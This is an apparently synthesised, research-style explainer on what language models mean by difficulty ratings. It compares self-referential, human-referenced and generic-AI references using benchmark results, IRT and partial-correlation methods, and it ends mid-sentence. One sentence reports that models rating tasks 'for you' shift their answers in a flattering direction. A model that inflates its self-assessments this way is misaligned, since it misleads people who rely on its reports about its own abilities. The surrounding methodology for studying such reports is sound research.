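# Whose difficulty do language models report? Self-referential and human-referenced difficulty ratings

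## What could a model mean when it calls a task hard?

A difficulty rating is a judgment of how hard a task is, given as a number, a label or a ranking. Teachers and test designers rate exam questions this way, and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce such ratings on request. When a person calls a task hard, listeners can usually assume that other people would struggle with it too. A language model's rating is harder to interpret, because the model learned the word "hard" from text that people wrote, mostly about what people find hard, but the tasks it fails at can be quite different. Its rating may reflect what it fails at itself, what people find hard, or a general idea of what is hard for AI systems.

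Two tasks from 2026 show how far these can differ. One is Problem 3 of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a two-day contest of six proof problems for pre-university students. According to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026), 666 contestants from 117 teams took part. The six members of the fourth-placed team together earned 10 of the 42 available marks on Problem 3, and the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) shows that none of them scored above 4 out of 7. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems without tools. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that a panel of three AI judges accepted all 24 solutions, and that human experts who graded one solution per problem gave each full marks.

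The other task is to say which way the little fox in a picture is looking. It comes from *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes only questions that three annotators, working independently, all answered correctly. The fox is looking left, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered "toward the observer" in all three attempts. The same model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

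The fox example is not typical of how models see, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. No model scored above 27.5% on their counting questions. On broader tests of visual counting, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7, compared with 94.0 for people.

### Whose difficulty?

Suppose someone asks each model to rate its task from 1 (trivial) to 10 (nearly impossible). A self-referential rating depends on the model's own failures, so Claude Opus 5 should rate the olympiad problem near 1 and GPT-6 Astra should rate the fox near 10. A human-referenced rating depends on how hard people find the task, even where the model's own results differ, so the olympiad problem should be near 10 and the fox near 1. Neither kind of rating is a mistake in itself, because "How hard is this?" doesn't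 specify for whom, though most writers would mean hard for people.

A model could also mean that a task is hard for AI models in general. Training text contains plenty of commentary on what AI does badly, and a model could repeat it without drawing on anything specific to itself. The two opening tasks cannot distinguish this generic-AI rating from a rating of the model's own difficulty, because other models did much the same on them. Three other models gave the same wrong answer about the fox on all nine of their attempts. On the olympiad, The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* cites an investor who gave the problems to four models from different developers and reported full marks for all four.

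To distinguish difficulty for one model from difficulty for its peers, we need a task on which that model performs differently from them. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a task, which is to count the copies of a small dot pattern in a larger field of dots. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got three of five images right, five models from Anthropic and Google got none right, and people averaged 4.3 out of five. The table shows roughly what rating each reference point would lead to.

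| What the rating follows | Olympiad Problem 3, rated by Claude Opus 5 | The fox, rated by GPT-6 Astra | Dot patterns, rated by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own failures | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| What people find hard | 9 or 10 | 1 | 2 |
| What AI models in general find hard | 1 | 10 | 9 |

A general idea of what is hard for AI also goes out of date quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. R&D World reports that the best AI system tested at launch scored 0.50%, although human testing had shown that every game was solvable. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that had learned from commentary at the launch would still call these games very hard for AI, including itself.

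A researcher can specify in the question whose difficulty the model should rate. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), for instance, has a model sort four questions from easiest to hardest for itself, and counts a question as harder if the model gets it wrong or uses more tokens (the word fragments models write in) on it. Researchers still have to measure whether the model's rating follows that instruction.

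### Three quantities

A study first needs the model's rating, preferably collected before the model has tried the task. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, each model rates every question from 1.0 to 10.0 in a fresh conversation and is told not to solve it. If the model had already worked on the question, it could infer the difficulty from that work.

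The own failure rate is the share of repeated attempts at a task that a given model gets wrong under fixed settings. Repetition matters because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a question once and miss it the next time. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, estimate a success rate by running K attempts and averaging the results; the failure rate is what remains:

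own failure rate ≈ 1 − (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

Here c is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, so three correct attempts out of ten give a failure rate of 0.7. This estimate is noisy when K is small. A model that fails half the time will get three wrong answers in a row one time in eight, so three wrong answers about a fox don't show that the failure rate is 1. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 attempts per question for small models, but only five for a larger, more expensive one. If a model fails a question half the time, the standard error is about 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with five.

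Human difficulty is how hard a task is for a stated group of people, measured from their results. The simplest measure is the share of test-takers who fail. On Problem 3, all six members of the fourth-placed team failed, if anything short of full marks counts as failure. But they were among the strongest young mathematicians in the world, and a problem that everyone in an ordinary classroom fails could be much easier.

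Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. In its one-parameter form, the probability that a person of ability θ solves a question of difficulty b is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, about 73% when ability is one unit higher, and about 27% when it is one unit lower. A computer then searches for the values of θ and b that make the observed table most probable. A question that half of all olympiad contestants miss will get a higher b than one that half of all schoolchildren miss, provided the two groups share enough questions to put them on one scale.

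The test-takers in the equation need not be human. If the rows of the table are AI models, b measures how hard a question is for AI models in general. The meaning of a published "difficulty score" therefore depends on whose results it was computed from. *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a much-used source of such scores by Ding, Deng and colleagues, draws on results from both people and language models. Its scores for the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, come from students. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) treats its scores for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, as derived from language models' attempts.

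### Measuring agreement

Ratings run from 1 to 10, failure rates from 0 to 1, and IRT difficulties on a scale of their own, so researchers mostly compare orderings. Take four invented tasks:

| Task | Model's rating | Own failure rate | Share of people who fail | A single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | solved |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | failed |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | solved |
| D | 9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | failed |

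Spearman correlation measures how far two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Without ties it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tasks and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The model's ratings put the tasks in the order A, B, C, D, and its failure rates put them in the order A, C, B, D. B and C each differ by one rank, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. People's results put the tasks in the order B, D, A, C, so S is 10 and the correlation is 0. In this toy case the ratings correlate with the model's own failures but not with human difficulty. Some studies correlate ratings with accuracy instead of failure, in which case good difficulty ratings give a negative correlation.

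AUROC suits tasks that each have only one outcome, solved or failed. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed task has a higher rating than a randomly chosen solved one, with ties counting half. The model failed B and D and solved A and C, which makes four pairs. The failed task has the higher rating in three of them (B over A, D over A, D over C), so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

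Neither measure depends on how high or low the ratings are overall. A model that rated the four tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4 would get the same scores, even though it would be giving an easy rating to a task it fails eight times in ten.

A rating can also do well on these measures by tracking surface cues instead of any of the references. Long questions and technical vocabulary tend to go with hard problems, and a model can detect both without any idea of how to solve the task. Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted a simple predictor that uses only the words in a question, giving rarer words more weight. On the AMC problems, its output had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, but only 0.25 to 0.47 with the models' own success rates. Question length alone correlated weakly with both, at 0.15 for people and 0.19 to 0.30 for models. So a correlation of 0.7 between a model's ratings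 and human difficulty is weaker evidence than it looks, since a predictor based only on word counts can achieve it.

### Under what conditions?

Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that difficulty depends on what counts as success as well as on who is trying, so a rating is ambiguous unless both are specified. Suppose a model solves a question on 30% of independent attempts. Judged on one attempt, it fails 70% of the time. If it gets five attempts and needs only one correct answer (a rule known as pass@5), it fails 17% of the time. If its most frequent answer across five attempts counts, and its wrong attempts always give the same wrong answer, it fails 84% of the time. A rating of "7 out of 10" with no stated success rule could accurately describe only the first of these failure rates.

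Tools can matter more than the number of attempts. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, solved 3.5% of Zhang and colleagues' 85 picture puzzles by looking and reasoning alone. It solved 50.6% when working as an agent that could write and run its own image-analysis code. People averaged 96.1%, at about half a minute per puzzle. Code helped most where a program could cut out a shape and match it elsewhere in the image. It did not help with counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope, on which all three agents in the study scored zero.

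The reasoning budget, or how much a model may write before answering, has a less regular effect. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored 86.6% on mathematics at its low reasoning setting and 92.0% at its high one. On the picture puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with no reasoning and 10.6% at the highest setting, which cost nearly a hundred times as much.

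How hard a task is for humans also depends on the conditions. The annotators of the fox picture could zoom in on the original image, while some of the models in that study received a resized copy. A fair comparison states the conditions for both humans and models, and the rating prompt should too. Otherwise, a model that assumes it has tools when it rates a task will look mistaken when its rating is compared with results collected without tools.

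### Difficulty and confidence

Much of the research on whether models can judge themselves concerns confidence, the stated probability that an existing answer is correct. A difficulty rating describes the task itself. Harder tasks often come with lower confidence, but not always. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, yet anyone who has found them can check them with certainty by multiplying them. A model can also be sure of a wrong answer to a task it fails every time. An observer who did not have the picture would take three identical replies about the fox as a sign of certainty.

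Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, both asked models for the probability that a proposed answer was true and trained them to predict, before any answer was proposed, whether they would know it. The results were encouraging, except that the second estimate was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, describe confidence as an inconsistent and overoptimistic predictor of correctness. Across 12 models and 38 tasks, they found that ratings of the effort a task took, or of the model's ability to do it, predicted failure at least as well as confidence did in most settings.

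Effort is close to difficulty in everyday speech, but in the main experiments the models rated effort after answering, when they could see their attempts. A model rating a task beforehand has only the task and whatever it retains from training about itself, people or other AI systems. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI grading of short answers, concludes that human and model difficulty are "not interchangeable", so people's results cannot simply replace the missing information about the model.

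## How far do human difficulty and model difficulty come apart?

If people and models failed the same tasks, self-referential and human-referenced ratings would rank the tasks in the same order and be indistinguishable. Telling them apart requires discordant items, tasks that are easy for people and hard for the model, or the reverse. The fox and the olympiad problem are both discordant, but two striking cases don't show how common such items are or where to find more.

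Several studies have given people and models the same tasks without asking the models to rate anything. Some counted failures, while others measured effort by how long people took and how much reasoning text the models wrote.

### Agreement within a type of puzzle, reversal across types

Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 100 small puzzles to 104 adults in the United States and to three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. There were five families of puzzle, with twenty puzzles in each:

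- Arithmetic: combine four given numbers to make 24.
- Maze: find a shortest path through a small grid.
- Rooks: place tokens on a board so that no two share a row or column, avoiding forbidden cells.
- Minesweeper: name one hidden cell that must be safe, or one that must contain a mine.
- Sudoku: find one cell where a given digit can legally go.

Every puzzle had between three and eight correct answers, because the main aim was to see which one people and models would choose. The comparison of difficulty was a secondary result. Wang and colleagues measured difficulty as the median response time for people and the median number of reasoning tokens over 100 attempts for models, excluding invalid answers in both cases. They put both measures on a logarithmic scale and subtracted each solver's average, so a score above zero means that a puzzle took more effort than usual for that solver.

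Within a family, people and models mostly agreed about which puzzles took more effort. Averaged over the five families, the Pearson correlation with people's scores was 0.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models agreed with one another about equally well, at 0.60 to 0.72. Results for single families are less certain because each has only twenty puzzles. On rooks, the correlations with people were 0.77 to 0.86, but for GPT-5.6 Sol on Sudoku and Gemini on arithmetic they were below 0.2 and could easily be zero.

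When Wang and colleagues pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlation between people and models became negative (−0.51 to −0.32), while the correlation between models, already positive, rose to between 0.76 and 0.88.

The reversal comes from differences between the families. Arithmetic took people the most effort of any family and took every model the least. Mazes took the models the most effort and were below average for people. Four invented puzzles show how this can outweigh the agreement within families:

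| Puzzle | People's effort score | Model's effort score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Arithmetic 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Maze 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Maze 2 | −1 | 2 |

Within each family, the second puzzle takes more effort for both people and the model, so the two difficulty orderings agree perfectly. Across all four puzzles, both columns average zero and have a sum of squares of 10, so the correlation is the sum of the row products divided by 10. Each row product is −2, which gives −8/10, or −0.8. The gap between arithmetic and mazes is larger than the gaps within them, so it determines the sign of the overall correlation. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

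Neither figure is the true correlation between human and model difficulty. The pooled one depends on which task families Wang and colleagues included, and it would probably change if arithmetic and mazes were left out. Human and model difficulty are likely to nearly coincide when a researcher draws every task from one family, but they may conflict when the tasks come from several.

The effort a model spends on a puzzle is also different from how often it fails. People solved 90.5% of the puzzles, and the models gave valid answers at least 98% of the time. The models therefore almost never failed the mazes, even though they used many tokens on them. A model could rate a puzzle's difficulty for itself by either measure. Ratings based on its failure rate would be close to 1 out of 10 for all 100 puzzles, while ratings based on its effort would be highest for the mazes.

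### The case for agreement

The strongest agreement between human and model difficulty comes from a task with no correct answers. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people which post in each pair of invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson set the difficulty in advance by choosing which slurs, if any, each post contained. The choice is quick when one post contains a racist slur and the other contains no slur, but when both contain the same slur, the judge has to weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies.

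People took 31% longer on pairs with the same slur than on other pairs, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. For single decisions, the correlation between a person's time and a model's token count was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged the decisions within each of the 28 combinations of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. A single response time depends on how fast someone reads and whether they are distracted, and averaging removes much of that noise. Random groups of the same size gave correlations no higher than those for single decisions, so averaging alone does not explain the rise.

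Every decision in this experiment had the same format, so the experiment is comparable to a single puzzle family rather than to the pooled set. The same comparison applies to earlier work by de Varda and colleagues, summarised by Davidson, which found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 within seven kinds of reasoning task. These results therefore fit with the agreement that Wang and colleagues found within families and don't contradict the reversal.

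The reason for the agreement is disputed. One objection is that models learn from worked examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, so the length of their reasoning could imitate people's. Davidson replies that many models also learn to reason through rewards for correct answers, and that these rewards mostly come from problems whose answers can be checked, unlike those in moderation. He concedes that models may have learned a general tendency to reason at length about close comparisons. On either account, tasks like these give little help in telling whether a model's rating refers to its own difficulty or to people's, because people and models find the same cases demanding.

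In mathematics the agreement is weaker, and it may disappear for the hardest problems. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) ran six models on 1,000 problems from each of two collections of competition problems, HARP and Omni-MATH, and compared features of the models' solutions with difficulty levels assigned by experts. The most predictive features, such as solution length and the probability of the solution's least likely token, correlated with the human levels at about 0.35 to 0.40. Whether the model's answer was right accounted for 13.5% of the variation in human level on HARP and 4.7% on Omni-MATH.

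Helzerman and colleagues then studied 360 problems from the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates. Contestants' scores correlated with the expert levels at 0.80, but features of the models' solutions correlated with them at below 0.10, and the models' accuracy stayed flat across levels. The problems span only three neighbouring levels, which tends to weaken any correlation, but this can't fully explain the result because contestants' scores still followed those levels closely. However, an automatic judge that agrees with human graders 86% of the time marked the models' answers. The six models were also older ones, such as GPT-4o mini, that don't reason at length before answering, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would do.

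### Easy for people, hard for models

In the New York Times Spelling Bee, players find as many words as they can using only seven given letters, one of which must appear in every word. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested 39 model configurations on 58 of these puzzles, varying the model, reasoning mode and token budget. They compared the words each configuration missed with the results of 10,000 human solvers per puzzle. The Spearman correlation between human difficulty and model misses was modest, at 0.28 to 0.42.

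Some of the words that models missed most often are very common:

| Word | People who found it | Model attempts that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| toon | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| papa | 88.8% | 95.7% |
| illicit | 84.3% | 98.3% |
| loll | 83.4% | 98.3% |

Two features of the study exaggerate the contrast. The newspaper offers players hints, such as how many words remain for each starting letter, and the models had none. Also, 30 of the 39 configurations used small open models from the Qwen3 family, the best of which listed only about 13 valid words per puzzle out of an average of 47. But weak models don't explain the whole contrast. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 configurations had 195 attempts at it. They missed it 93.8% of the time, succeeding in only 12 attempts. Even if all 12 successes came from the nine configurations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini,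 those stronger models still missed it in 33 of their 45 attempts.

The word "data" is surely in the models' vocabulary, and no configuration listed a word with a forbidden letter, so the problem was finding valid words, not checking them. Tuck and Verma hypothesise that models favour typical letter patterns and pass over words with doubled or repeated letters, but they did not test this.

Economists measure effort by paying people to do tasks that are tedious but not difficult. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models, and each model attempted each task 20 times. Adding three numbers of up to three digits was the easiest, with every attempt correct. Counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits was among the hardest, with 27.2% of attempts correct. Models copied a string of nine special characters correctly 37.0% of the time and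 completed a six-by-six Sudoku 25.0% of the time.

Belotti and colleagues did not measure people on these tasks, so the tasks' difficulty for people has to be inferred from what they are for. Counting zeros takes patience more than skill. The Sudoku result is less convincing evidence that human and model difficulty differ, because many people would also struggle with it and because the models had at most 2,048 tokens for their reasoning and answer together, with any attempt that ran over counted as wrong. Sudoku caused almost no failures in the study by Wang and colleagues, where a model only had to place one digit legally, so the name of a task is evidently not enough to predict whether it is hard for a model.

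Models can also fail questions about facts that many people pick up from films, songs and the news. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open models on 8,640 French quiz questions, each with four options and a difficulty level set for human players. All 30 models chose the correct diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville. Only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of the Hunger Games films, gets from a merchant, fewer than guessing would produce on average.

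Overall, the models' accuracy fell as the human difficulty level rose, from 0.60 on beginner questions to 0.52 at the next level and 0.48 on expert questions, but this pattern varied by topic. Mosolova and Seddah picked the six topics that were easiest for models and the six that were hardest, and had five French speakers answer the same questions. On the hardest topics, people did better than the models, and the people's scores declined gradually from beginner to expert questions. At every level, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

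The flat line near 25% means that questions written for beginners were no easier for the models than questions written for experts. Guessing would produce the same line, so it doesn't mean that the models have a different scale of difficulty within those topics. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because it comes from five people and from topics chosen because models did badly on them. These questions are still useful as discordant items, because the human difficulty label is visible in the material and is wrong for the model.

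### Hard for people, easy for models

Items that people find hard but models usually get right have become easier to find. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) uses a Dutch word puzzle in which the solver gets three clues and has to name the one word that fits them all. For example, the clues might be a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession, and the answer *advocaat*. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles and were right 54% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, was right 88.8% of the time. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them, and includes an older OpenAI model for comparison.

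| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed. Some of those puzzles are probably not very hard for people in general. If each person had a 54% chance of solving any given puzzle, all three would miss about 19 of the 200 by chance. They all missed 43, so many of those puzzles must be harder than average, but three attempts per puzzle are too few to tell which ones.

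The table also shows that the two kinds of difficulty are related, since both models did better on puzzles that more people solved. Word frequency partly explains this. Van Noord and Voors found that puzzles with more common answers were easier for both models and people, with Spearman correlations of 0.45 and 0.34 respectively. Someone who knows only that a word is rare could therefore make a fair guess at the difficulty for either group.

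Human and model difficulty also differ in contest mathematics, where models earned perfect olympiad scores in 2026, and in school and university exams, where nearly all models solve many of the questions that students find hard.

### Does the gap grow as models improve?

On this test, puzzles that are hard for people but easy for the model have become much more common, while puzzles that are easy for people but hard for the model have become rare. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of puzzles solved among those that all three people had missed more than doubled, and the failure rate on puzzles that all three had solved fell from 21.1% to 4.7%.

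Stronger models' failures seem to be more concentrated on the puzzles that people also find hard. Multiplying out the table shows that GPT-4.1 failed about 82 of the 200 puzzles on average, with just over a third of those failures on the 43 puzzles that nobody solved. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 22, with just over half on those 43. In the Spelling Bee results, the correlation with human difficulty was also higher for the stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, at 0.41 to 0.42, than for most of the Qwen3 models, at 0.28 to 0.30. This difference could partly be an artefact, since a model that finds very few words gives little information about which ones are hard for it. But neither study suggests that better models' failures match human difficulty less closely, at least on word puzzles.

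Other tasks that are easy for people have also become easier for models, as the ARC-AGI-3 games did. Belotti and colleagues found that average accuracy on their eight tasks rose by 21 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, released seven months apart. Average accuracy for counting zeros was 27.2%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro already reached 85%. Progress on the French quiz is harder to judge because Mosolova and Seddah tested only open models. Larger models generally scored higher but were still worse on popular culture than on history and geography.

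Hard mathematics, word puzzles and exam questions supply plenty of items that are hard for people but easy for the strongest current models. Items that are easy for people but hard for these models have to come mostly from detailed visual tasks, such as the counting and picture puzzles they still fail. For smaller models, researchers can also use other items, including trivia about everyday culture and spelling puzzles. Researchers have to measure the failures again for each new model, whatever its size.

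## How can a study tell which reference a rating follows?

Suppose a researcher has a model's ratings for a set of tasks, the model's own failure rates on them, and the results of people who tried the same tasks. The ratings may correlate with both kinds of difficulty simply because human and model difficulty overlap. Researchers can use four tests to separate them. Each possible kind of rating should give different results:

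| Test | Self-referential rating | Human-referenced rating | Generic-AI rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Still correlates with the model's own failures after controlling for human difficulty and other models' failures | Still correlates with human difficulty after controlling for the model's own failures | Correlates with other models' failures, with little left for the model's own |
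| Discordant items that are easy for people and hard for the model | High | Low | High only if other models fail them too |
| Changing the subject of the question | Ratings "for you" predict the model's failures better than ratings "for AI in general" | Ratings "for you" follow human difficulty | Ratings "for you" and "for AI in general" do equally well |
| Using another model as the predictor | The model usually predicts its own failures better than other models do | No advantage | No advantage |

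### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third explains. To control for the model's own failure rate, a researcher fits a straight line that predicts the ratings from the failure rates and records each rating's residual, which is how far it is above or below the line. The researcher does the same for human difficulty and correlates the two sets of residuals. The partial correlation is positive if tasks that the model rates as harder than its failure rate predicts also tend to be harder for people than that rate predicts.

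The three ordinary correlations are enough to calculate it. With R for the rating, H for human difficulty and F for the own failure rate, the partial correlation between ratings and human difficulty is

r(R, H given F) = (r_RH − r_RF × r_HF) / √((1 − r_RF²)(1 − r_HF²))

Swapping H and F gives the partial correlation between ratings and the model's own failures.

In an invented example, the ratings correlate at 0.50 with human difficulty and at 0.35 with the model's own failure rate, and these two correlate with each other at 0.60. The partial correlations are:

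- Human difficulty: (0.50 − 0.35 × 0.60) / √(0.8775 × 0.64) = 0.39
- Own failure rate: (0.35 − 0.50 × 0.60) / √(0.75 × 0.64) = 0.07

Because human and model difficulty overlap, ratings that followed only human difficulty would correlate with the model's failures at 0.30. The correlation of 0.35 alone is therefore little evidence of self-knowledge. The larger of the two original correlations always gives the larger partial correlation, so partial correlation doesn't change which reference the ratings correlate with more strongly. It shows how much of the weaker correlation remains after controlling for the other reference.

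Detecting a generic-AI rating requires another control, the average failure rate of other models. Suppose a model's ratings correlate at 0.50 with its own failures and at 0.55 with other models' failures, and the two failure rates correlate at 0.85. The partial correlation with the model's own failures is again only 0.07. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) uses this kind of control to study whether models can predict their own behaviour. It cautions that a positive result is necessary for self-knowledge but not sufficient, because the model's predictions may rely on some general feature of the tasks that the other models' average misses.

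### Correcting for noise

The calculation above treats the measured failure rate as exact, but it is an estimate from a limited number of attempts. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. The two correlate at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature reduces this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's rough impressions of the heat reduces it only to 0.33, which looks like a real link between ice cream and drowning. Similarly, controlling for a noisy failure rate removes only part of its influence, and the rest can look like a link between ratings and human difficulty.

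Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from real differences rather than chance. For failure rates, it depends on the number of attempts and on how much the tasks differ. If the true failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, K attempts per task give a reliability of K/(K + 2), which is 0.33 for one attempt, 0.60 for three and 0.94 for thirty. It is lower if most of the true rates are close together.

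A standard correction by the psychologist Charles Spearman, which Moss (2026) sets out in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. If the failure rates in the invented example have a reliability of 0.6 and the other measurements are exact, dividing by √0.6 raises the correlation between ratings and failures from 0.35 to 0.45, and that between human difficulty and failures from 0.60 to 0.77. The correlation between ratings and human difficulty stays at 0.50. The partial correlations with the ratings then become 0.27 for human difficulty and 0.12 for the model's own failures, so noise in the failure rates had made the ratings look more human-referenced than they were.

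Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. In this example, the conclusion depends on which one is right:

| Reliability of the failure rate | Partial correlation with human difficulty | Partial correlation with own failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

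Below a reliability of 0.49, the model's own failures explain its ratings better than human difficulty does. At 0.42, noise accounts for the entire remaining link between the ratings and human difficulty. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) gives a formula for this kind of threshold and applies it to the lower end of the effect's confidence interval, which would require a reliability above 0.42 here.

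The correction can be unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a small simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1. The reliability is also an estimate, and Moss shows that confidence intervals can be too narrow if they ignore this.

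Running more attempts per task is a safer way to reduce the noise. Adding more tasks does not solve the problem and can make it worse, because a larger sample makes a spurious leftover correlation more likely to reach statistical significance. Noise in the human results has the opposite effect, making ratings look less human-referenced than they are, which could matter a lot if only three people tried each task. Noise in the ratings weakens both correlations in the same proportion, so it does not favour either reference.

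### Discordant items

The two references are easier to tell apart on discordant items, where they predict opposite ratings. A researcher could take twenty tasks that people usually solve and the model usually fails, and twenty with the reverse pattern, and compare the average difficulty ratings. If the first group gets higher ratings, the model isn't just reporting human difficulty, but it could still be reporting what AI in general finds hard. To check for this, the researcher should include some items on which the model does much better or worse than other models.

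Choosing items by their results introduces a bias. Some items will look hard for the model because it was unlucky in a few attempts, and its true failure rate on them will be lower than the measured one. The researcher can avoid this by using one batch of attempts to select items and a new batch to measure the failure rates. Finding discordant items within each type of task also helps. If all the items that are hard for the model are mazes and all the easy ones are arithmetic, the comparison depends on how the model rates those two types of task, however many items there are.

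### Changing the subject of the question

A researcher can also ask in separate conversations how hard the same task is for "you", for a typical adult, for capable AI models in general, and without specifying anyone. The rest of the prompt should stay the same. Blandfort and Pawar compare "you" with "capable AI agents in general" in this way.

Comparing the unspecified rating with the other three shows which meaning of "hard" the model uses by default. This is useful even when the ratings are inaccurate, because a rating might refer to the model's own difficulty and still be wrong. The researcher then compares each set of ratings with measured results for the model, for people and for other models.

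Different ratings for itself and for people aren't enough to show that a model has self-knowledge. Suppose a model rates three tasks 3, 5 and 8 for a typical adult and 1, 3 and 6 for itself. Every rating is two points lower, perhaps because the model has learned that AI is good at tests, but the order is the same. If the model's own failures follow a different order, its ratings for itself predict that order no better than its ratings for an adult. Blandfort and Pawar also found that asking about "you" shifted answers in a flattering direction, so a researcher should compare both the order and the level of the ratings.

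### Can another model predict the failures equally well?

If model B can predict model A's failures as well as A can, A's ratings give no evidence of privileged access, meaning information A has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person who wakes up and is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer. Song and colleagues would call a self-report introspection only if it is more reliable than any report a third party could make with the same amount of computation or less.

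This is a stricter requirement than having a self-referential rating. Model A's training data might include published test results for an earlier version of A, which could help it predict which tasks it will fail. Model B, trained on the same data, might predict A's failures equally well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher trains both models on the same records of A's behaviour and compares their predictions.

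It is also important to have both models predict both sets of failures, because one of them may just be better at judging tasks. These AUROC values are invented:

| Ratings from | Predicting A's failures | Predicting B's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Model B | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Model A predicts its own failures 0.08 better than B predicts them. A also predicts B's failures 0.04 better than B does, so part of its lead comes from judging tasks better in general rather than from self-knowledge. Each model predicts its own failures only 0.02 better than it predicts the other's.

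A real advantage can be hard to detect when the models fail the same tasks. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of small open models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so they made a separate comparison on the questions where only one model was right.

### Comparing AUROC with Spearman correlation

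Studies often report an AUROC for the model's own failures and a Spearman correlation for human difficulty. The two numbers are on different scales, and converting between them requires the share of tasks that the model failed. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, derive a general relationship between AUROC and rank correlation. If each task is either solved or failed, no two ratings are tied and p is the share of failures, it becomes

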